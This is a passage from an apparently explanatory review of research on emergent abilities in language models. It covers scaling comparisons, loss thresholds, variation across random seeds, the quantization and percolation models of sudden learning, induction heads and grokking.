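The most informative comparisons are between models in the same family that differ in size but had the same training. All eight GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens and all three PaLM models on 780 billion, so when a larger model can do something that a smaller one in its family can't, size is the likely reason. LaMDA's improvement in arithmetic is harder to attribute to size. It came between the 29-billion-parameter model, trained on 132 billion tokens, and the next largest, which had 69 billion parameters and was trained on 292 billion tokens, so both size and data more than doubled.

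Comparisons between model families can't support a claim about scale, yet some of the best-known examples of emergence depend on them. Wei and colleagues list three abilities for the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, the smallest PaLM model in their survey. These abilities count as emergent because models from other developers had failed, including some many times larger. On a further 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, despite having more parameters and more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and the way PaLM splits numbers into digits may be among the reasons. They say that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed. For example, following instructions at first seemed to require training a 68-billion-parameter model on examples of instructions, but another team soon got a similar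 result with 11 billion parameters.

Apparent emergence also depends on the prompt. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) treats emergence as a property of a model, task, metric and prompt in combination, and limits its conclusions to the model sizes tested. Most of the 2022 cases used prompts with worked examples, so some of the jumps may reflect a growing ability to learn from the prompt rather than a separate new skill for each task.

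The BIG-Bench sorting is still useful as a rough record of how often larger models did better. Scores rose with scale on 125 of 210 tasks, or about 60%, counting the 67 emergent tasks and the 58 smooth ones. On five tasks, most of them tests of social bias, larger models did worse. This supports the general expectation that a larger model will be able to do more, but it is much less useful for predicting which of the remaining tasks will improve next. Wei and colleagues found no clear trend in the types of task that were emergent. Arithmetic and mathematics, the source of the most famous examples, had a relatively low share of the emergent tasks.

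Published scores can't establish how sudden the gains are either, because developers of large models usually train each size only once, and there are no models at the sizes in between. A lucky or unlucky random seed at one size can create a jump in the scores or hide one. To find out how sharp the change is, a researcher has to train models at the intermediate sizes, several times each.

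## Experiments that train many models under controlled conditions

Researchers who train the models themselves can choose the model sizes and the number of runs. They keep the data, the network design and the training method the same and vary one factor, such as the number of parameters or the random seed. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and test them to see when a capability appears. They repeat the run to see whether it appears every time.

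Training many models is expensive, so researchers mostly trained small ones for the experiments in this section. Most have fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the largest has 32 billion. In several experiments, the researchers deliberately put examples of the task in the training data. Those results can show whether a capability depends on scale and whether it arrives abruptly, but not whether unplanned capabilities will appear.

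### Scores plotted against loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained the two smaller models on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, tested it on twelve tasks, and plotted each score against the checkpoint's pretraining loss.

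When the researchers plotted scores against loss, the three models followed the same curve. A small model that had trained for a long time did about as well as a large one that had reached the same loss sooner. When the researchers plotted scores against training compute, the models followed different curves on most tasks. Loss was therefore a better guide than compute to what a model could do, at least among models with the same data and design.

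On eight of the twelve tasks, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the right token, and then rose gradually. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Their shared threshold is less surprising because two of the tasks are exams in the same format and the other two contain the same problems. Since the scores rose gradually after the threshold, the result is better evidence for a threshold than for a sudden jump.

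The team also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each. All of them stayed close to chance on the four hard tasks, so their scores alone would not have shown that progress was coming.

To test the objection that the metric creates the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score. Under both measures, models began to do better than chance at about the same loss as before. The Brier score improved earlier, but the researchers argue that this was not progress on the task. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors for all four options, and lower is better. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and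 colleagues suspect the same thing happened when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA, because by their reckoning only the largest LaMDA model did better than a uniform guess.

They propose to call an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If the amount of data is fixed, a scaling law then turns the loss threshold into a minimum model size. Suppose loss falls with the number of parameters N as

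L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the irreducible loss, and N₀ and α are positive constants. An ability with a loss threshold η then requires at least

N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. The result is very sensitive to the threshold. If α is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5 above L∞, lowering it by just 0.1 multiplies the required size by about nine. The value of 2.2 also can't be applied to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how software cuts it into tokens. Nor do the researchers think larger models are guaranteed to reach further thresholds.

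### Equal loss and unequal abilities

Two models with the same loss on the same text can have different abilities, so loss alone does not determine what a model can do. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) found such pairs in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. They took models trained mostly on English and continued pretraining one version of each on Basque text alone and another on a mixture of Basque and 20% English. They then measured perplexity on Basque text (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) and accuracy on multiple-choice tests in Basque. They also gave the models short puzzles without words. In one kind, the prompt contains several lists of numbers, each followed by its largest number, and the model has to continue the pattern for a new list.

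| Starting model | Perplexity, with / without English | Basque tests, with / without English | Puzzles, with / without English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.35 / 3.58 | 34.1% / 28.9% | 43.4% / 20.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.82 / 2.79 | 42.5% / 35.2% | 47.8% / 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.73 / 1.82 | 55.8% / 54.8% | 42.0% / 41.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.52 / 1.48 | 49.4% / 46.0% | 50.2% / 43.6% |

The clearest case is the Llama 2 13B pair, in which the version whose extra training included no English predicted Basque slightly better but scored seven points lower on the Basque tests. The gap was much smaller for Llama 3.1, which could already predict Basque well when the extra training began.

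The checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model suggest a cause. With English in the mixture, accuracy on the Basque tests rose by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Without English it never rose sharply, even though perplexity changed in nearly the same way. But the two versions had already diverged in the first few steps, when the Basque-only model's score on the puzzles fell almost to zero. The sudden change of language had apparently damaged its in-context learning, which it needed to follow the examples in a test prompt. Elhady and colleagues found support for this explanation when they included English in only the first 10% of the steps, and the models did about as well as with English throughout.

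They present the result as a challenge to the view that models with similar loss have similar abilities. It is a weaker challenge to Du's own experiment, in which every model trained on the same mixture from the start. But both versions of each model predicted the same Basque text, so different test texts can't explain the result. A model can predict one kind of text well and still be poor at using a prompt of another kind.

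Three papers report mismatches between loss and task performance, even among models trained on the same data. *Nexus* (2026) changes the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, and gets better task performance at nearly the same pretraining loss in models with up to 3 billion parameters. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in how strongly training pulls their parameters towards zero. Lower loss usually went with better task performance, but some models with similar loss performed differently, and some with lower loss did worse. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), which studies very deep networks, a standard network reached a slightly lower training loss than a new design called Keel but did worse on the tasks.

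Other researchers are more confident that loss predicts capabilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss and pretraining data have the same capabilities, whatever their size, design or settings. The 2026 exceptions suggest that this is a good approximation but not a universal rule. A developer whose model reaches a target loss has reason to expect roughly the abilities of earlier models with that loss and data, but a particular ability may be missing.

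### Hundreds of runs that differ only in their seeds

Abilities can also differ between runs when only the random seed changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers (the usual network design for language models) on two tasks, with 250 models of each size for counting and 200 of each size for addition. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write out 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce sequences of 60. The addition models trained on lengths of up to 35 and were tested at length 40.

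At many model sizes, runs with the same data and settings split into two groups, one that failed almost completely on the longer problems and one that mostly succeeded. The share of successful addition runs rose gradually with model size.

An invented example shows why this can look like a sudden gain. Suppose a failed run scores 2%, a successful run scores 90%, and the chance of success rises steadily with size.

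| Parameters | Chance of success | Average of many runs | Most common score | One run per size, lab A | One run per size, lab B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 million | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 40 million | 40% | 37% | 2% | 2% | 90% |
| 80 million | 60% | 55% | 90% | 90% | 2% |
| 160 million | 80% | 72% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 320 million | 95% | 86% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

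Lab A would report a leap in ability between 40 and 80 million parameters. Lab B would report an ability that appeared at 40 million, vanished at 80 million and returned at a larger size. Either lab would have to train many models of each size and average their results to see that the chance of success had risen steadily.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their addition runs. The most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the average score and the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose more gradually. In the counting task, they could pick out one seed number whose scores jumped with size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. Reusing a seed number doesn't meaningfully link a small model to a large one, so each point on such a curve is a separate random draw.

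The pattern was gradual except at the smallest sizes, where no two-layer addition model could handle the longer problems well but some three-layer models could. The researchers call this threshold the minimum capacity for the task. Success can first become possible at a size well below the one at which a typical run succeeds, so a series with one run per size will often miss that smaller size. In the invented example, a lab would need 14 runs at 20 million parameters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

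To check whether the exact-match metric had created the two groups, the researchers also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, which changes continuously as the model improves. The runs still formed two groups on this measure.

Variation between random seeds can also make a larger model look worse. In the counting task, as the networks became wider, average accuracy fell and then recovered. The accuracy of the successful runs rose throughout, but fewer runs succeeded over part of the range of widths.

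This explanation works best for models that are close in size. In the invented example, about 44% of labs with one run per size would see a success followed by a failure at some larger size. Some BIG-Bench curves do rise and fall this way, and Zhao and colleagues think split outcomes are the cause. But GPT-3's largest version is 13 times the size of the next largest, and the chance of success could rise from almost zero to near certainty over that gap. The seed would then explain very little of the jump.

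### Two groups in a language model and in a grammar test

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues simulated separate runs with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. For each of 80 random seeds, they reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

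The 0.5-billion-parameter model's scores depended on the share of MMLU questions in the mixture. At 5%, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored at about the guessing level or higher. At 10%, every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model also scored at about the guessing level or higher.

A score near zero on a test with four options means that the model failed to produce valid answers. The models therefore split mainly by whether they had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question. This matters for the many MMLU subjects on Wei's list of emergent abilities, because a model may know an answer before it can give it in the required form. The smaller model went through the training data twice and the larger one five times, so the comparison between them does not isolate the effect of size.

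The two groups were also visible in the loss on MMLU answers, and according to a statistical test, these losses were very unlikely to have come from a distribution with a single peak. The overall training losses of the 80 runs, however, formed a distribution with one smooth peak, so a developer who looked only at overall loss could not have told which runs had relearned the format.

In a third experiment, small models learned to turn English statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front gives the correct question. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main clause's auxiliary works. All the question examples in training were like the first sentence, so a model could get them all right with the wrong rule, moving the first auxiliary. The researchers also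 included statements that were not turned into questions, whose structure encouraged one rule or the other.

When 90% of those statements favoured the correct rule, models with three layers scored around 70% on the unambiguous test sentences. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero, because the larger models applied a rule more consistently even when it was the wrong one.

The grammar experiment also suggests that sudden gains don't always reflect a gradually rising chance of success. When the researchers increased the share of helpful statements to 10%, even the average over 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80%.

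### Random timing within a training run

A capability can also appear at different times in different runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of open language models, giving researchers ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It reports that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined individual abilities with ten seeds at each of the same sizes and found much more variation.

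One test gives the model a string of numbers and then the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. The researchers looked for the first checkpoint at which the right number was the model's most likely answer. Some of the smaller models never reached that point. All ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million, but at different times in training. Larger models reached it earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the right number stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Late in training, checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. Because probability is a continuous measure, the metric can't have caused the jump.

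The researchers traced the change to the model's attention heads. An attention head assigns each earlier token a weight, which controls how much information from that token goes into the prediction. Before the jump, two of the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and the other on the token to copy. The researchers then inserted the attention weights from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. Replacing the weights of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the rest of the earlier model was already nearly good enough to do the task.

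The same pattern appeared in three other tasks, such as continuing a numbered list. But each main test used a single prompt, and the jump could come at a different time for other prompts for the same task. A benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of prompts, so its score could rise gradually even if the model's performance on each one jumped suddenly.

Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task with a known solution to see what makes an attention pattern hard to find. The model receives a row of binary digits and has to produce a second row, in which each digit depends on whether a fixed set of positions in the first row contains an odd or even number of ones. With 8 digits, the models learned every version of the task. With 16, they struggled most when the set contained about half the positions. With 32, they learned almost no versions within 10,000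 steps except those with sets of one position or of all 32. These results fit the number of possible sets of each size. There are 560 ways to choose 3 positions out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32.

When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right positions, the models learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Giving the models more heads also helped. The researchers suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern, which would explain why larger models succeed earlier and more often. For example, if each head had a 5% chance of learning a pattern in a given period, the chance that at least one would learn it would be 34% with 8 heads and 81% with 32.

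### Facts that a model learns only above a threshold

Some sharp transitions don't depend on the random seed. For *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) wrote biographies of 320,000 invented people, giving each a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They mixed the biographies with ordinary web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They had each model complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

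With the data mixture fixed, small models learned almost none of the biographical facts, but above a certain size, accuracy quickly rose to more than 60%. Accuracy also had a threshold in the share of biographies in the training data. A model with 70 million parameters scored below 1% when biographies made up 25% of the data or less. Its score rose to 7% when the share was 30%, to 40% when it was 40%, and to 58% when it was 45%. The researchers repeated these runs with three seeds, and the scores at each share had a standard deviation of about three percentage points or less. That spread is too small for the runs to have split into successes and failures.

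Longer training did not remove the threshold. At a share of 20%, the 70-million-parameter model still scored close to zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The transition also appeared in validation loss, the loss on text held back from training, so exact-match scoring did not create the threshold.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited capacity. A small model lowers its loss most by using its capacity on web text, which makes up most of the data and is full of patterns still to learn. As the model grows, each additional unit of capacity brings less improvement on web text, until at some size storing a biography lowers the loss more. Because all the biographies are equally common, they become worth learning at about the same size, and accuracy rises sharply.

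If the loss on web text falls with model size M as a power law with exponent α, the theory predicts that a fact has to appear with a frequency of at least

f ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

before the model learns it. The researchers measured α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. In an experiment with biographies of different frequencies, they found 1.152. A model ten times as large should then learn facts that are about 14 times as rare, compared with 19 times in the prediction.

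They found a similar relation in the published Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how common a fact is. But real facts differ widely in frequency, so their thresholds should fall at many different model sizes. A general knowledge test may therefore improve smoothly even if each fact has a sharp threshold, which fits the smooth curves that Du and colleagues found for general knowledge.

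The capacity explanation also led to the surprising but correct prediction that removing some biographies would raise accuracy, because the rest would then appear often enough to be learned. With a larger set of biographies and a 410-million-parameter model, keeping 25% of them raised accuracy from near zero to 24%, and keeping 50% raised it to 37%. Keeping 62.5% left it near zero. A developer who knew only that the model had learned nothing from the full set might have wrongly concluded that the model was too small or the data useless.

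### From small models to the largest ones

The evidence that these results apply to the largest models is strongest where the same relation holds across a wide range of sizes. Du's loss curves cover models from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and the frequency relation for facts appears in models that other developers trained for general use. The evidence about random seeds covers a much narrower range. Baherwani's language models have at most 410 million parameters, and the researchers say they don't know whether their results extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

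The modified Qwen models are larger, but they are not independent pretraining runs. Full pretraining runs might vary more than the 80 copies did, because the copies all began with the same lower layers, and the experiment leaves out any differences that would have arisen there. Full runs might also vary less, because the copies had to recover from damage with a small amount of narrow data, while a normal run provides far more text and many more chances to learn a skill.

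Small models may also be unusually sensitive to how researchers train them. Lourie and colleagues tried many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update. Only 8% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. The researchers couldn't see a scaling law when they tried 4 combinations per size, and they needed 256 to estimate one accurately. They didn't study random seeds, but their result makes it risky to infer from a few badly tuned small models that scaling is irregular or that a capability is out of reach.

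Larger models are generally more likely to succeed, which is reassuring for old tasks. But developers train the largest models in the hope of abilities that earlier ones lacked, and those abilities may be as uncertain at the new size as copying a string was at 14 million parameters. Even the ten successes out of ten at 410 million parameters are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. A developer who can afford only one very large run cannot measure the failure rate at that size. If the chance of acquiring some ability were 80%, one run in five would end without it, possibly with exactly the loss that the scaling law had predicted.

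## Mathematical models and internal mechanisms of sudden learning

In several of the controlled experiments, a skill appeared suddenly even though the change was barely visible in the overall loss. Some researchers try to explain this with simplified mathematical models of learning, which they test by training small networks. Others examine trained networks to find the parts that carry out a task. If researchers could use either approach to identify what has to happen before a capability appears, they would have better grounds for expecting it than the record of past successes.

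### A smooth loss curve built from sudden steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that the loss curve is smooth because it averages over a very large number of small jumps. In their model, knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, such as a single fact or a rule for continuing a list of numbers. A network either has a piece or lacks it. It learns the pieces in order of how often they help with prediction, and these frequencies follow a power law. If each prediction depends on one skill, the share of predictions that depend on the kth most common skill is

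p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss by the same amount d on every token that needs it. A network with the first n skills still has the extra loss d on every token that needs a later skill, so its average loss above the irreducible level L∞ is

L_n − L∞ = d(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

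Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L_n − L∞ ≈ d n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

The removable loss therefore falls as a power of the number of skills. The table shows the exact sums for α = 1, where ζ(2) is about 1.645.

| Skills learned | Share of predictions that need the latest skill | Removable loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.006% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.00006% | 0.06% |

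The hundredth skill helps with about one prediction in 16,000, so learning it barely changes the average loss. On the tokens that need it, though, the loss drops by the full amount d all at once. The average loss can therefore fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill suddenly.

The power law in the loss comes from the power law in the frequencies. If each skill were half as common as the one before, the removable loss would halve with every new skill, which is much faster than any power law. The order of learning matters too, because a network that learned rare skills first would improve very little until it reached the common ones. The assumption that every skill gives the same benefit per use matters less, because Michaud and colleagues tried several alternatives and still got exact or approximate power laws.

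The jumps come from assuming that skills are all-or-nothing, but the average loss hardly depends on that assumption. If a network learned each skill gradually before starting on the next, its loss curve would look almost the same. A smooth scaling law is therefore not evidence that skills are discrete.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. Loss then falls as a power of model size, with exponent α. They also assume that a network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a skill, which gives a smaller exponent for data, α/(α+1). This relationship can be checked against the scaling law that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models, where the exponent is 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given 0.34 for parameters, the quantization model predicts 0.25 for data, which is close but too low. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports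 that the model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps as well.

### Tests of the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data that met its assumptions. They trained small networks on a mix of 500 tasks. Each task was to determine whether three particular digits in a row of 100 binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The networks learned each task suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while average loss fell smoothly as a power law. This confirms that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built both the separate skills and the power law into the data.

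The results for real language models are much less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many skills at once. They also acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per size.

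They then tried to identify individual skills. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they worked out how training on each token would change the parameters, and grouped tokens that would produce similar changes. Many of the groups made sense. One consisted of tokens that continued a numerical sequence. Loss in the Pythia family fell as a power law with exponent 0.083, so the sizes of the groups should have followed a power law with exponent −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

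The researchers consider this rough agreement, but the uncertainty is larger than the scaling exponent the measurement is supposed to explain. Halving the removable loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills if α is 0.083, but about 18 times as many if α is 0.24.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) provides better evidence for hidden jumps. It splits changes in loss into separate directions in parameter space, then groups examples whose loss changed in similar ways. In networks trained on arithmetic and on English text, some groups improved suddenly while the overall loss curve stayed smooth. This supports the idea that a smooth curve can average over many jumps, but not the claim that networks learn everything in jumps.

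The power law also has rival explanations. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) mentions experiments in which loss followed a power law even though the data, such as random walks on graphs, had no obvious power law. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that general features of networks and training determine the exponents, and that the data affect only the coefficients. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the regularity of the loss strongly suggests that a simple explanation exists, but nobody has found it yet.

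### Skills built from simpler skills

The quantization model treats skills as independent, although many useful abilities combine several. A model that answers a French question about opening hours has to understand French, find the right line on the page and read the time. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) argues that such combinations can appear suddenly even if their parts don't.

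Suppose a task needs n simpler skills, and a network has an independent probability p of learning each missing skill at every training step. The chance that it has learned them all after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

The table gives the results for p = 0.01.

| Training steps | Task that needs 1 skill | Task that needs 5 skills | Task that needs 10 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 1% | 0.01% |
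| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 49% | 24% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 60% |
| 500 | 99% | 97% | 94% |

Between steps 100 and 300, the chance of having a given skill rises by half, while the chance of having all ten rises nearly sixtyfold. The arithmetic is the same as for exact match on a ten-token answer, with skills in place of tokens.

Okawa and colleagues tested the idea with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. They trained it on circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, but left out some combinations. The network learned the training combinations first. After about 20 passes through the data, it could draw new combinations that differed from a training example in one feature. After about 40 passes, it suddenly learned to draw a small blue triangle, which differed from every training example in at least two features.

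Their measure of success multiplied the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right. When they averaged the three instead, progress looked smooth, so the jump came partly from the scoring rule, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But someone who asks for a small blue triangle needs all three features to be right. The training examples also mattered. With a less helpful set of combinations, the network drew triangles where it should have drawn circles, and further training on missing combinations either failed to fix the error or made the network forget what it had learned.

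*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a model's competence at combinations of skills should improve almost as fast as its competence at single skills. The disagreement is mostly about measurement. In the theory, each piece of text requires several randomly chosen skills, and a model's competence at one skill is its success on texts that need it. A single-skill score therefore already measures how well the model uses that skill together with others. The theory assumes the scaling law and assumes that errors on comprehension questions closely track the removable loss, so it does not explain how training produces the skills.

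Its most interesting consequence concerns capabilities absent from the training data. With 10,000 basic skills there are about 400 trillion combinations of four, more than any training set could cover. A model that handles even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways that were not in its training data. *Skill-Mix* (2023) tested this by asking models to write short texts that displayed several named language skills on a given topic. GPT-4 often succeeded with five skills, and by the paper's estimate at least a third of those successes involved a mix of skills and topic that was not in its training data. Each individual skill, however, has a Wikipedia entry or listing.

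### Percolation and shared structure

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation for sudden gains. They suggest that when a network learns a general structure in the data, such as the grammar of a language, its performance on several tasks that depend on that structure may improve together. They propose calling a capability emergent only if its improvement is nonlinear, other tasks improve at the same time, and the network has just learned a structure that the capability depends on.

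To test this, they invented a language with 900 entities, such as people and objects, and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. A sentence was valid only if its grammar was correct and its properties suited its entities. For instance, a man could walk, but a telephone could not. They trained a small transformer on new sentences at every step.

The network learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At about step 1,000 it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together, and soon afterwards it improved sharply at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences around given words. The loss fell at the same point, so the scoring rule can't be the only cause of the sudden improvement. Much later, the network learned which descriptions suited which entities. It scored 30–35% on this test, whereas memorising the pairs it had seen would have given at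 most 20%.

The researchers explain this last gain with percolation theory, which describes how separate clusters join up as links accumulate. Each entity and property is a point, and a sentence that pairs them adds a link. If the network has seen that men can be tall, that lawyers can be tall and that men can walk, a chain of links connects "lawyer" to "walk", so the network can infer that lawyers can walk. With few links, most points are in small clusters. For E entities and K properties with random links, a large cluster starts to form at about √(EK) links. One class in the experiment has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so the threshold is about 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairs.

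This predicts that four times as many properties should double the number of steps before the gain. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties, the delay before the gain in matching descriptions to entities did grow with the square root of that number. But the delay before the gain in unscrambling descriptive sentences grew with the 3/2 power, so four times as many properties made that delay eight times as long, and the exponent rose to almost 2 when they doubled the number of entities. They have no explanation for this. The theory therefore predicted how the delay grows for learning the structure itself, but not for a task that depends on it.

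### The order in which language models learn

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of dependence in general-purpose language models in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*. They tested checkpoints from four model families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of such tasks. For example, one simple task is to turn "run" into "running", and one combination is to turn "run" into "RUNNING".

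Models learned the tasks in a similar order even when they came from different families and had different training data. Copying came first and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. This similarity depends on using the same accuracy threshold for every model, and it weakens considerably if the threshold is a fraction of each model's best score. In 54 of 76 cases, a task that combined simpler ones reached the accuracy threshold no earlier than its parts. In 19 it came before one of its parts, and in three before both, so learning the parts first is common but not necessary.

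Liu and colleagues could also predict how accuracy on a combination changed during training without testing the checkpoints on it. They compared the network's internal activity on that task with its activity on other tasks, then averaged the learning curves of the most similar ones, using weights. The predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only the simple tasks for comparison, the average error rose in every model, so knowing when a model learned the parts was not enough to predict when it would learn to combine them. The method also needs examples that the model already answers correctly, so it can reconstruct when a known ability appeared but can't identify one that no model has yet.

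A trained model may also fail to combine skills on request, even if it has each of them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave open models prompts with examples of simple tasks, then asked them to combine the tasks. The examples sometimes lowered performance, because the models generally had trouble recognising which skill belonged to which step.

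### Why these models rarely name the next capability

The mathematical models explain why a capability can appear suddenly, and why several may appear together. To forecast a particular capability, a researcher also has to know which skills it needs and how common they are in the training data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasts would be possible if someone could estimate how often a skill helps with prediction. The estimate wouldn't have to be very accurate. With the exponent of the Pythia models, overestimating a skill's frequency tenfold would mean underestimating the required model size about eightfold. That is a large error, but the forecast would still be usable.

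Listing the skills is a harder problem. In the experiments with parity tasks, coloured shapes and invented sentences, the researchers wrote the list themselves, but nobody has such a list for writing software or proving theorems. In the quantization model, performance on a task improves suddenly if the task needs one skill or several of similar frequency, and gradually if its skills differ widely in frequency. A researcher who can't list the skills can't tell which will happen. These theories therefore support the expectation that more training will bring more skills, as long as the data still contain useful ones to learn, but they are little help in predicting the next skill.

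### Induction heads

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks start from an ability a network already has and look for the parts responsible. Their best evidence comes from switching off or changing a part. If the behaviour then changes as expected, that part helps to cause it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a pair of attention heads that continue repeated text. Suppose a page mentions "Madame Fournier" and later repeats "Madame". One head has already marked the position of "Fournier" as coming after "Madame". The other, the induction head, searches for a position with that mark and raises the probability of "Fournier". The heads Baherwani and colleagues found in their copying task worked in much the same way.

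Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure improved abruptly early in training, when induction heads formed. Single-layer models showed no such improvement, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. When the researchers changed the design so that each position automatically carried information about the previous token, single-layer models could form induction heads and also improved abruptly. Switching off the induction heads in small trained models removed most of their in-context learning. For larger models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

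Later work shows why it is risky to extend such a result to larger models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) switched off different kinds of heads in 12 language models. Learning a task from examples in the prompt depended mostly on function vector heads, which represent the task the examples share, rather than on induction heads. This was especially true of the larger models. Many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so induction heads may be a step towards the main mechanism in larger models.

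### Grokking and modular addition

Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then starts to get them right. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described it in small networks trained on arithmetic. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside one such network.

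They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It learned to represent each number as an angle and to add two numbers by combining their angles with standard trigonometric identities. For inputs x and y, the score it gives to a possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

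cos(2πk(x + y − c)/113)

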